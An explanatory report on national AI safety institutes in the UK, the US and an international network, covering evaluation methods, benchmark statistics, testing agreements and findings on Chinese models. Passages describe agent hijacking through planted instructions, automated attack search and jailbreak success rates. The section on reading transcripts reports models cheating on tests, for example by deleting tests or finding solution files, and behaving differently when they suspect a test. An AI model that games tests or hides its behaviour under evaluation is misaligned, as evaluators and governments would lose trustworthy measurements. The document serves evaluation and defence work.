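# National AI Safety Institutes: How They Produce Evaluation Methods and Safety Guidance for Governments

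## What is a national AI safety institute, and what do governments want from it?

A national AI safety institute is a publicly funded body that tests advanced AI models, publishes methods for testing them, and advises the rest of its government on the models' risks. The first two, in the United Kingdom and the United States, date from November 2023. Both have since dropped "safety" from their names, and the American one has been renamed twice, but "AI safety institute" is still the most convenient term for the whole group.

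The institutes exist because governments know less about AI than the companies they deal with. A department choosing a chatbot for its staff, a legislature drafting an AI law, and an agency guarding a power grid against hackers who use AI all need to know what current models can do. Developers publish test results, but they pick the tests themselves. Outsiders have trouble checking the results because the newest models may be unreleased and a company's terms of service often forbid users to try to break its protections. According to slides from NIST (2026), the US measurement agency that houses the American institute, agreements with developers let the institute's staff use models before and after release, exchange results with the company in confidence, and attack the models under a waiver of the usual terms.

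Defense has become a more pressing reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an executive order of June 2, 2026, in which President Donald Trump directed agencies to harden federal systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security. Agencies can't do much of that without some idea of what an attacker's model can do.

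### Two institutes and a network

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which said that safe AI required "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations", but few such tests existed. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that the Commerce Department would set up a US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That same week, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and turned the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team the government had assembled earlier that year, into the UK AI Safety Institute.

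According to NIST, the two bodies soon ran a joint pre-deployment test, which examines a model before its public release. In November 2024, the US Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

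The International Network has no authority over its members. They use it to compare methods, which matters because two governments can test the same model, get different answers, and be unable to tell whether the tests or the test conditions caused the difference. In December 2025 the US institute hosted members in San Diego, alongside the machine learning conference NeurIPS, to discuss automated evaluations, and in February 2026 the group published a list of agreed practices and open questions. By then it had changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The US also has aims beyond the technical work that the new name describes. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence among the purposes of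 American participation.

### New names and new missions

The British institute changed its name first, on February 14, 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Kyle said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Its tests for dangerous capabilities continued as before. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been the focus from the start, which seems about right given where most of the testing effort had gone.

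The American change went deeper. In its May 2024 strategy, the US AI Safety Institute defined its field broadly as risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office in January 2025, but the institute remained. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The full title of the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes the new center as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science".

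Under the new mission statement the center is, before anything else, industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. The tasks that follow are mostly services to government, and they still stand on the page for NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*:

- write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
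- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of abilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
- assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones, and the state of international competition;
- look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways in);
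- develop tests and carry them out with other agencies, among them the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies;
- oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and work for US dominance of international standards.

The list no longer includes individual rights, or public safety as a general heading. It now includes competition with other countries and resistance to their regulation. Testing for weapons and cyber risks stayed, as did the voluntary agreements, and NIST (2025) confirmed that the center would keep its place in the organization. In a statement published in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wanted the institute to survive, welcomed all this as a continuation of the institute's "core mission".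 That description is accurate for the testing of dangerous capabilities but overstates the continuity in the rest of the list.

The institute's work on AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) came to serve the new interest in competition. In January 2025, still under its first name, the institute published experiments on hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an agent by planting instructions where the agent will read them. Staff later built on this work with a system that searches automatically for stronger attacks. By March 2026, according to NIST's slides, CAISI was using the system to compare American models with Chinese ones, and reported that the Chinese models were much more vulnerable.

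The White House made further requests in July 2025 with America's AI Action Plan, which recommends more than 90 federal actions. More than 25 of them name NIST. They include maintaining tests related to national security, publishing guidelines that help agencies evaluate AI systems for themselves, and examining Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. In the March 2026 slides, CAISI lists five focus areas for itself. The first three, in order, are the spread of AI through the US economy, an international environment that favors American AI, and tracking competition with China.

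The institute's third name came from Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Trump signed on September 29, 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in new official material, while existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording. By the next day, NIST's general page on AI was titled *Super intelligence*. By October 12, the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The Commerce Department does not appear to have announced the change with a statement like Lutnick's, so it can be dated only to the two weeks or so after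 the order.

The mission barely changed this time. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy, reproduced the opening task in 2025, and the current version differs in only two details. It uses "SI" instead of "AI", and it refers to NIST staff in general instead of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

In federal documents, SI ("superintelligence") covers everything in the existing legal definition of AI, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set. A film recommendation service would qualify, so the phrase "SI systems" in a NIST title doesn't indicate how capable the systems are. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and that some agencies still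 write "AI".

### Why a measurement agency?

NIST, originally called the National Bureau of Standards, has been the US government's measurement laboratory since 1901. It calibrates instruments, keeps official time, and sells reference materials, which are samples whose composition it has certified. A food laboratory can check its equipment by measuring one of these samples and comparing the result with the certified value. Using the samples is voluntary for most purposes, but laboratories buy them because results are more useful when others can check them.

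NIST has no general power to inspect an AI company, fine it or stop it from releasing a model, but it suited a safety body because the 2023 order treated safe AI as partly a measurement problem and NIST already worked on measurement. It had also published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, in January 2023. It probably helped that the Commerce Department could set up an office inside an existing agency without waiting for Congress to pass a law, and that a developer has less to fear from showing an unreleased model to a laboratory than to a regulator that might punish it for what it finds. The drawback is that a developer can also refuse to show the laboratory its model.

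A company that ignores NIST's guidance breaks no law, although NIST develops the guidance much as US agencies develop regulations, by publishing a draft and collecting comments from the public. To issue a regulation, an agency normally needs authority from Congress. The final text has the force of law, and companies that violate it face penalties.

But later laws, orders and contracts can make the guidance binding. NIST issued its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 as a voluntary guide for operators of critical infrastructure, and in 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it. A government buyer can also write a NIST publication into a contract, which binds the supplier that signs it. Readers therefore have to check for such changes to learn who must now follow a document that was voluntary when NIST published it.

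### What the institutes produce

The institutes give governments methods for testing AI, the results of their own tests, guidance on managing risks, and advice to particular agencies.

A method is a way of running an evaluation, which is a planned test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. The hijacking experiments tested what agents can be made to do. The US institute's staff built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files, so they could attack agents in something like a normal workplace without affecting a real one.

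Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a recent example, DualChem, which consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI developed it under a research agreement announced in February 2025 and released it in October 2026. The institute changed its name twice between those dates. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best model answered roughly 67% correctly. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn from widely distributed tests, and a high score may then reflect memory more than skill.

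Governments usually want to know whether a model makes a person more capable, which a score like this can't settle. This is called uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than with whatever they would otherwise use. Suppose that 100 beginners plan a laboratory procedure with an internet search and 20 succeed, while 30 of another 100 succeed when they also have a chatbot. The uplift is ten percentage points. FedScoop uses the word a little more loosely, to mean help beyond what the user already knows, which leaves out the comparison with an internet search. The difference matters a good deal when the information is easy to find online. DualChem, as FedScoop describes it, grades models' answers and involves no beginners attempting a task, so it can suggest uplift but doesn't measure it directly. NIST is now working on how to measure uplift properly. In November 2026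 it announced a draft, a typical methods output, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and it will take public comments until February 22, 2027.

Test results are the second product. In April 2026, for example, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run the model on their own machines, so an institute can test it without the developer's permission. The developer cannot recall copies already downloaded, and a skilled user can retrain one to remove its safeguards.

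Safeguards are measures that a developer adds so that a model refuses or blocks harmful requests, such as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. They are harder to design for requests that could be innocent. In Scale's tests, the models often recognized that a chemistry question was potentially dual-use, meaning that the answer could serve beneficial or harmful ends, and answered it anyway. This is not in itself a failure, because many such questions come from students and working chemists. The more worrying result was that models did not refuse more often when they rated the risk high and the benefit low, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

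Risk guidance is advice on what to do about dangers of this kind. The US institute's main early example was its guidelines for developers on managing the risk that people misuse their models, which reached a second public draft in January 2025. Unlike an evaluation method, which explains how to find out what a model can do, the guidelines cover what a developer should do before and after finding out.

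The last product is direct advice, often to a single agency. CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, the federal government's central purchasing agency, evaluate AI during procurement for USAi, a platform where agencies can try out AI models. The institute also chairs TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a task force that includes the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health, and the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War (the Defense Department's newer name). One of its stated goals is to give partners in the national security agencies findings they can use in their own work. The institute's public reports therefore don't cover everything it tells the government.

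## How do the institutes develop and publish methods for testing AI?

The US institute's main guide to testing language models is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, released as a draft on January 30, 2026. In an automated evaluation, software marks the answers, often with the help of another language model. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft draws on the institute's experience of testing frontier models (the most capable ones) with leading American organizations, and on measurement research at NIST and elsewhere.

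*Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on the institute's blog by staff members Keller, Steed and Bergman, says that many evaluations don't state precisely what they measured, some reports omit error bars, and many give no human score for comparison. It also lists questions that the field had not settled, such as how to tell whether a model has already seen a benchmark's questions and when one model can reliably grade another. AI 800-2 offers preliminary answers to several of them.

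NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff at organizations that build, deploy or test AI, but it also invited comments from people who only read the results, such as procurement specialists. The comment period lasted 60 days, until March 31. NIST wanted to know which practices were already established and which were still emerging, and when another kind of test would be more useful than an automated benchmark. It did not plan to publish the comments, so the public has mainly seen those that commenters posted themselves.

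NIST does not appear to have issued a final version of AI 800-2 by early December 2026. The International Network still cited the January text as an initial public draft in July, and NIST's news page for the institute shows no final version since then, although the page doesn't list every document.

### From a question to a reported score

The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 divides testing into three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the test, and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the practices in each stage one by one.

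An evaluator first decides what the test is for. Suppose a tax agency wants a model to draft replies to taxpayers, and a clerk will check every reply. The agency mostly needs to know how good a typical reply is. If the model could also issue refunds by itself, a rare but expensive mistake would matter more than the average. NIST's draft describes measuring worst-case behavior as an emerging practice, meaning that people have begun to do it but haven't agreed on how.

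The evaluator then looks for a benchmark that suits the purpose. This depends partly on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Keller and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that measures accuracy on math problems while its users make claims about "mathematical reasoning". The tax agency could make the same mistake with an accountancy exam. A high score would be good evidence that the model knows tax law but rather poor evidence that a worried taxpayer could understand its letters.

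In the second stage, the evaluator designs a protocol, the full procedure for putting questions to the model and scoring its answers. NIST wants the protocol to allow fair comparison between models, resemble real use, control costs and, when the purpose requires it, bring out the model's best performance. These aims conflict. Identical prompts make a comparison look fair, but a prompt that suits one model may confuse another. Asking each question several times shows how much the answers vary, but it multiplies the cost.

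The evaluator then writes the code, runs it, tracks the results and looks for bugs. The draft also discusses sensitivity analysis, which here means rewording a prompt to see whether the score changes. If the tax agency's preferred model drops ten points when someone rephrases the instructions, the original score depended partly on how the instructions were worded.

The last stage covers analysis and reporting. The draft identifies two sources of random variation in a score. A model may answer the same question differently each time, and a different set of questions would have produced a different score. NIST also warns that prompt format and test conditions can shift results in ways the statistics don't capture. Evaluators should consider publishing results for individual questions alongside the average. Releasing transcripts, the records of what the model received and produced, is another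 emerging practice. Finally, evaluators should limit their claims to what the test measured. For example, they can report that a model answered 75% of a set of exam questions correctly, but that result doesn't show that the model understands tax law.

### What commenters wanted changed

The Princeton researchers liked this structure but thought NIST had given too much weight to accuracy and too little to reliability. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. The same agent often succeeded on one attempt and failed on the next under identical conditions. Two agents can both succeed 70% of the time while one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different ones each day. An office can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but can do little about the second agent's failures.

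Princeton University's comment also reports that accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability barely improved. The researchers call the findings preliminary, and they used only a few benchmarks and no models released in 2026. Their argument doesn't depend much on the trend, because an average can hide inconsistency in a model of any age. They want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of runs as a tradeoff between cost and certainty, and running each task five times would make a test about five times as expensive.

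The researchers also found that τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, marked some answers incorrectly. An agent that was rightly confident it had solved one of these tasks would look overconfident. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, almost every agent appeared better at predicting its own failures.

A second objection came from civil rights groups. *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which the National Fair Housing Alliance sent with 17 other organizations, describes a trial of the draft that tested whether language models steer homebuyers toward different houses according to race. The alliance concluded that the most important decisions come in the first stage, because an evaluator who never sets out to look for discrimination can follow every later step and still miss it. Its staff also checked the raw data by hand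 and found invented content and broken prompts that the automated scoring had missed.

The signatories want NIST to name discrimination in areas such as housing, lending and employment as something to test for. The draft lets evaluators choose this objective, so the dispute is over whether NIST should prompt them to. The change seems unlikely while the institute's mission no longer mentions individual rights.

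The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) raises a different concern. The draft is mainly for technical staff, but insurers, regulators and certification bodies increasingly rely on evaluation results and may have no technical staff.

### How much can 200 questions tell a buyer?

On February 19, 2026, three weeks after the draft, NIST published a companion on statistics, AI 800-3. NIST's *New Report* explains the companion's central distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Evaluators often report one percentage without saying which they mean, and the two need different calculations.

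If a model always answers the same 150 questions on a 200-question benchmark correctly and the other 50 incorrectly, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 75%. This figure has no statistical error because every further run would produce the same score.

Its generalized accuracy is less certain, because the 200 questions are now treated as a sample from a much bigger pool, and another 200 might have been a little easier or harder. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one such sample to the next. The simplest way to calculate it is to divide the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the standard deviation here is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433. Dividing by √200 gives 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 6 points,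 on either side of the score, so it runs from 69% to 81%.

Running the test again won't narrow that range, since this model's answers never change. Adding questions will narrow it, but slowly. It would take 800 questions to cut the error from 6 points to 3.

A second, equally consistent model might score 80% on the same benchmark, answering ten more of the 200 questions correctly than the first. It is less clear whether it would also do better on similar questions. Its standard error is 2.8 points. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(3.1² + 2.8²), or about 4.2 points. The lead is then 5 points, give or take 8, so the second model could be anywhere from 3 points worse to 13 points better. A purchasing officer shouldn't pay much extra for it on this evidence.

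But the samples aren't independent, because both models answered the same questions. A paired comparison accounts for this because it measures the difference on each question. Suppose the rival gets all of the first model's 150 right, plus ten more. Because the models differ on only ten questions, the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.5 points. The rival's lead is then 5 points, give or take 3, which is fairly clear evidence that it is better.

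Pairing helps because a hard set of questions lowers both models' scores, and subtracting one score from the other cancels much of that effect. It doesn't always help, though. If the rival gained 40 questions and lost 30, as one would expect if the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the margin would be 8 points again. An evaluator needs the results for each question to tell these cases apart, which is a good reason to publish them.

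AI 800-3 also demonstrates a more ambitious method, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. The method estimates how capable each AI model is and how difficult each question is at the same time. In a simple version:

log-odds of a correct answer = model's ability − question's difficulty

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A model with an ability of 1 has about a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and about a 27% chance for a question of difficulty 2. "Mixed" means that the method treats question difficulties as random draws from a wider population, which lets it estimate generalized accuracy.

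NIST tried this on 22 frontier models and three well-known benchmarks. The GLMM gave similar accuracy estimates to simpler methods, usually with narrower error ranges. The ranges are narrower partly because the GLMM assumes more, for instance about how difficulty is spread across questions, and they will be misleading if those assumptions are badly wrong. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data, and that a failed check may reveal a problem with the benchmark.

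The question estimates also showed that chemistry was especially hard for the 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The difficulty labels supplied by the question writers were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Perhaps different things are hard for people and language models, or perhaps the labels were not very accurate.

The method can also separate inconsistency from difficulty, which is relevant to the Princeton objection. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of penguins and the other about logical fallacies. The models' results on the penguin problems were more consistent for each question than their results on the fallacies, but varied more from question to question, a difference that the averages don't show.

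None of these calculations corrects for a badly chosen benchmark. The 6-point margin covers chance in the selection of questions, assuming they resemble a random sample from the pool that matters. It doesn't cover errors from a model having memorized the answers, or from using an accountancy exam to measure how well a model writes letters to taxpayers.

### An international version

The International Network has written its own guide, based partly on the American one. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the eight points of agreement that the Network published in February 2026, after the San Diego meeting two months earlier. Most of the points are broad, for example that evaluators should have a clear objective, report their methods and uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may work differently across them. Members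 did not agree on how much to disclose, what to prioritize when money is short, or how flexible a standard report template should be.

The UK, which coordinates the Network this year, led the work of expanding the list into a more detailed guide. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the guide was ready in July, when members met in Seoul alongside a machine learning conference. The guide is for third-party evaluators, outside organizations that test models for governments and businesses.

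The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* follows roughly the same order as AI 800-2 and refers readers to it for more detail at most steps. This gives the American draft some influence abroad before NIST has finished it. The Network adds more practical instructions, particularly on how to bring out a model's capabilities.

On construct validity, the Network wants evaluators to define the ability they are measuring before they run any tests, test its components separately, and explain how the chosen tasks relate to the real world. They should also read some of the questions where they can. An evaluator can download a public benchmark and produce a score without reading any of its questions.

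The guide then describes two ways a benchmark can become less useful. The first is saturation, when the best models all score so highly that the test no longer separates them. The second is contamination, when a model has trained on the questions or on others in the same format. The Network suggests keeping questions or answers private, as Scale AI did for its chemistry benchmark.

NIST is applying the same remedy. In July 2026 it announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a program that grades models on data that only NIST provides, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the program will begin with large models that handle both images and text. Because the questions are secret, outsiders can't check them for mistakes, and τ-bench shows that tests can contain them. To address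 this problem, Canada's institute argued in a paper accompanying the guide for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, while withholding information such as data on weapons or details of successful attacks on safeguards.

Much of the guide is about elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, for example with better prompts or tools. An evaluator who uses poor prompts or tools may conclude that a model can't do something when it can, which is a serious error if the task is breaking into a computer system. The Network allows prompts and settings to differ between models when the aim is to measure each model's best performance, but scoring should stay the same.

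There is an opposite danger. An evaluator who tries 50 prompts and reports the best result has partly found a prompt that happens to suit those particular questions. The Network calls failure to guard against this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its solution is to divide the questions into separate sets:

- a handful, perhaps two to five, for looking at how the model behaves;
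- about 70–80% for trying out prompts and settings;
- about 20–30% for the final score, which nobody looks at until the tuning is over.

This protects the result but leaves fewer questions for the final score. If an evaluator with 200 questions keeps 50 for the final score, the margin of error for a model that scores 75% doubles from 6 points to 12. The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. With a small benchmark, though, an evaluator may have to choose between tuning the test well and measuring the final score precisely.

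Automatic graders need testing as well. A computer can mark a multiple-choice answer by matching letters, but for an essay or a laboratory plan, evaluators often use another language model with a rubric, a list of criteria for each mark. The guide requires them to compare the grader's marks with human judgments on a representative sample. It also mentions prediction-powered inference, a technique that uses such a sample to correct the overall score. In a simple case, suppose the grader passes 80% of 1,000 answers. People then mark 100 of those answers and pass 70, while the grader passed 75 of the same 100. The grader seems to be about 5 points too generous, so a better estimate for the whole set is 75%. This estimate still has a margin of error, partly because people marked only 100 answers.

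Evaluators also have to read transcripts, because a score can be wrong for reasons the average doesn't show. A model may misunderstand the instructions or quietly decline to answer. It may also cheat by looking up the answers online, deleting a software test it can't pass, or finding a solution file left in the test environment. The Network recommends cutting off internet access unless the task needs it, and using other models to search large numbers of transcripts for signs of cheating.

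A harder problem is that models sometimes behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. Evaluators can report when a model mentions that it suspects a test, but a model that doesn't mention it may still have noticed. The Network treats detecting this unspoken awareness as an open research question.

### Turning the advice into software

Two teams that each wrote all their testing code from scratch would probably introduce different bugs. To avoid this, UK AISI offers Inspect, a software framework that anyone can use. A test in Inspect has a dataset of questions, a "solver" that puts them to the model, and a "scorer" that marks the replies. The tax agency could put its sample letters in the dataset, its prompt in the solver and its marking rules in the scorer. To test another model, it would only need to change the model's name.

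Inspect makes several of the Network's recommendations easier to follow. It connects to the model, handles errors and logs the results, so a second team can see what happened and try to repeat it. Its parts are separate, so an evaluator can adjust a prompt without accidentally changing the scoring. It also comes with many public benchmarks, which saves time but makes it tempting to use whatever is included.

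The logs are useful only if they are kept with details of how the test was run. The Network wants evaluators to record the exact model version, the company serving it, the prompts, the settings and the code version. The company matters because nominally the same model can be less capable with one provider than with another, for example if one stores the model's parameters less precisely to save money.

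Inspect can run a benchmark but cannot be used to check whether the benchmark measures the right thing. The Network's guide recommends Inspect and Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore, to third-party evaluators, but gives no figures for how many use either.

### What the methods miss

The most basic criticism of automated benchmarks is that they favor abilities that a machine can score. Checking whether a model picked answer C is much easier than checking whether it gave sound advice over a long conversation, so evaluators tend to produce more tests of the first kind. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts this criticism. It warns in its guide that automating can lead evaluators to test a convenient substitute for what they wanted to measure. It recommends that they decide deliberately whether to automate, check automatic marks against human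 ones, and combine automated tests with other methods. The housing alliance's experience suggests that these recommendations are sound. However, evaluators need time for human review, and lack of time is one of the main reasons to automate.

The guide also leaves out much of what governments most want to know. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists omissions that include attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, assessments that need subject experts, and tests of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. The guide also excludes uplift studies, open-world evaluations and building new tests. It doesn't cover interpreting results either, so a government following it would still need help to decide what a score implies for policy. AI 800-2 covers somewhat more of this,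 with a whole stage on analysis and reporting and more material on agents.

Other publications fill some of the gaps:

- Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) starts from the fact that people use applications built on models, and discusses how to test the whole application.
- NIST's ARIA program, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, adds deliberate attacks and field tests with human users to ordinary model testing.
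- AI 800-4 draws on workshops and a literature review to describe current practices and problems after deployment, when a benchmark score may no longer be a good guide to how a system behaves.
- In August 2026, NIST (2026) introduced a framework called TEVV-Athlon, which organizations can adapt to assess the real-world effects of many kinds of AI.

This is a reasonable range of topics, but more of it is frameworks and open questions than procedures an evaluator could run now.

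Developers also replace models faster than the institutes can write guidance. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August, while AI 800-2 was apparently still a draft. Agents have made the delay more noticeable, since tests that score answers to single questions can't capture how a system works through a long task and makes its own decisions.

NIST responds in the draft that the science is developing rapidly and the guidelines will change with it. The delay mainly harms advice about particular settings, which may go out of date within months. The reasons for defining an ability before testing it, or for withholding some test questions, would apply to almost any model. NIST promised guidelines for further types of evaluation when it released AI 800-2, and its November draft on uplift is one of them. The Network has said that its next guidance will pay particular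 attention to agents.

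## How do the institutes test particular models, and what have they found?

A closed model runs only on computers that its developer controls or approves, so an institute needs the developer's consent to test it before release or with its safeguards removed. To test an open-weight model, an institute only has to download it and have enough computing power to run it.

### Agreements and downloads

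The US institute made its first testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to MeriTalk, it has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements also cover joint research and allow testing in classified facilities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By that date the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

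Developers often give the institute a version of the model with weaker safeguards or none. If a tester asks the public version to break into a computer and it refuses, the tester learns that the safeguards worked that time, but not whether the model had the skill. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS task force.

UK AISI had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024 and studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. It also depends on developers' cooperation, and it announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day as the American agreement. In late 2024, the UK and US institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and they published their findings that November and December.

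The American institute has not published most of its results. NIST's list of the institute's news has only a handful of reports on named models, and all of those since the start of 2025 have been about Chinese models, with American models included for comparison. The institute's agreements with developers probably explain part of this, since a developer that shares an unreleased model expects discretion, while the institute has no such obligation to a company whose model it downloaded. UK AISI publishes much more about American models.

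### One test from start to finish

The US institute's test of GLM-5.2 is a good example because the institute published most of the settings. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the model's weights on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran the model on their own cloud servers. They did not use Z.ai's service, where the model's behavior, especially its safeguards, may differ somewhat.

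The staff used the settings Z.ai recommended. To check their setup, they repeated two tests Z.ai had already reported, one in science and one in mathematics, and reproduced its scores. Without this check, a setup mistake could look like a weakness in the model. They also used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Scores were 5–10% lower without it.

The institute then tested GLM-5.2's abilities in cybersecurity, software engineering, science and mathematics. It also tried to hijack agents built on the model, and sent the model harmful requests about hacking and sensitive questions about biology to see which it would answer.

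Some safeguards are part of the model itself, which has learned to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs that the developer runs around the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions. To compare GLM-5.2 fairly with American models on the ability tests, the institute used versions of the American models without the outer filters, so that blocked questions wouldn't lower their scores. It left the trained refusals in place in both the American models and GLM-5.2.

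It also gave every model the same budget on each of the long software and hacking tasks, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The budget on the hardest tasks was usually a million "weighted" tokens. Each token the model wrote counted in full, each new token it read counted as 0.23, and every token it read, new or repeated, counted as another 0.02. An agent that wrote 500,000 tokens and read 10 million, of which only a million were new, would have used 930,000. The weights stop an agent from exhausting its budget just by rereading its notes.

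The institute combined the scores using item response theory, a method from school testing that has the same basic formula (ability minus difficulty) as the mixed model in AI 800-3. On the institute's ability scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro a few months earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek's model scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times higher, so it would solve about 93% of tasks on which DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance.

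Most officials would find a score like 460 points hard to use, so the institute also expresses it as a time lag. It finds the American model with a similar score and checks how long ago that model came out. GLM-5.2 was roughly six months behind, because it performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

CAISI (2026) completed the assessment on July 8 and published a summary on July 17, a month after Z.ai released the weights. Anyone could have downloaded the model in the meantime. A government can use a test on this schedule to learn what to prepare for, but the results come too late to affect the release.

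### How far behind are the Chinese models?

The US institute's evaluation of September 2025 covered three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). It compared them with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI and Opus 4 from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these results:

- The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
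- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.
- Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to follow an attacker's planted instructions.
- The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards). The American models answered 8%.
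- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

Downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His claim is much broader than the evidence, which covered three models from one company. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, later did much better on some of the same kinds of test.

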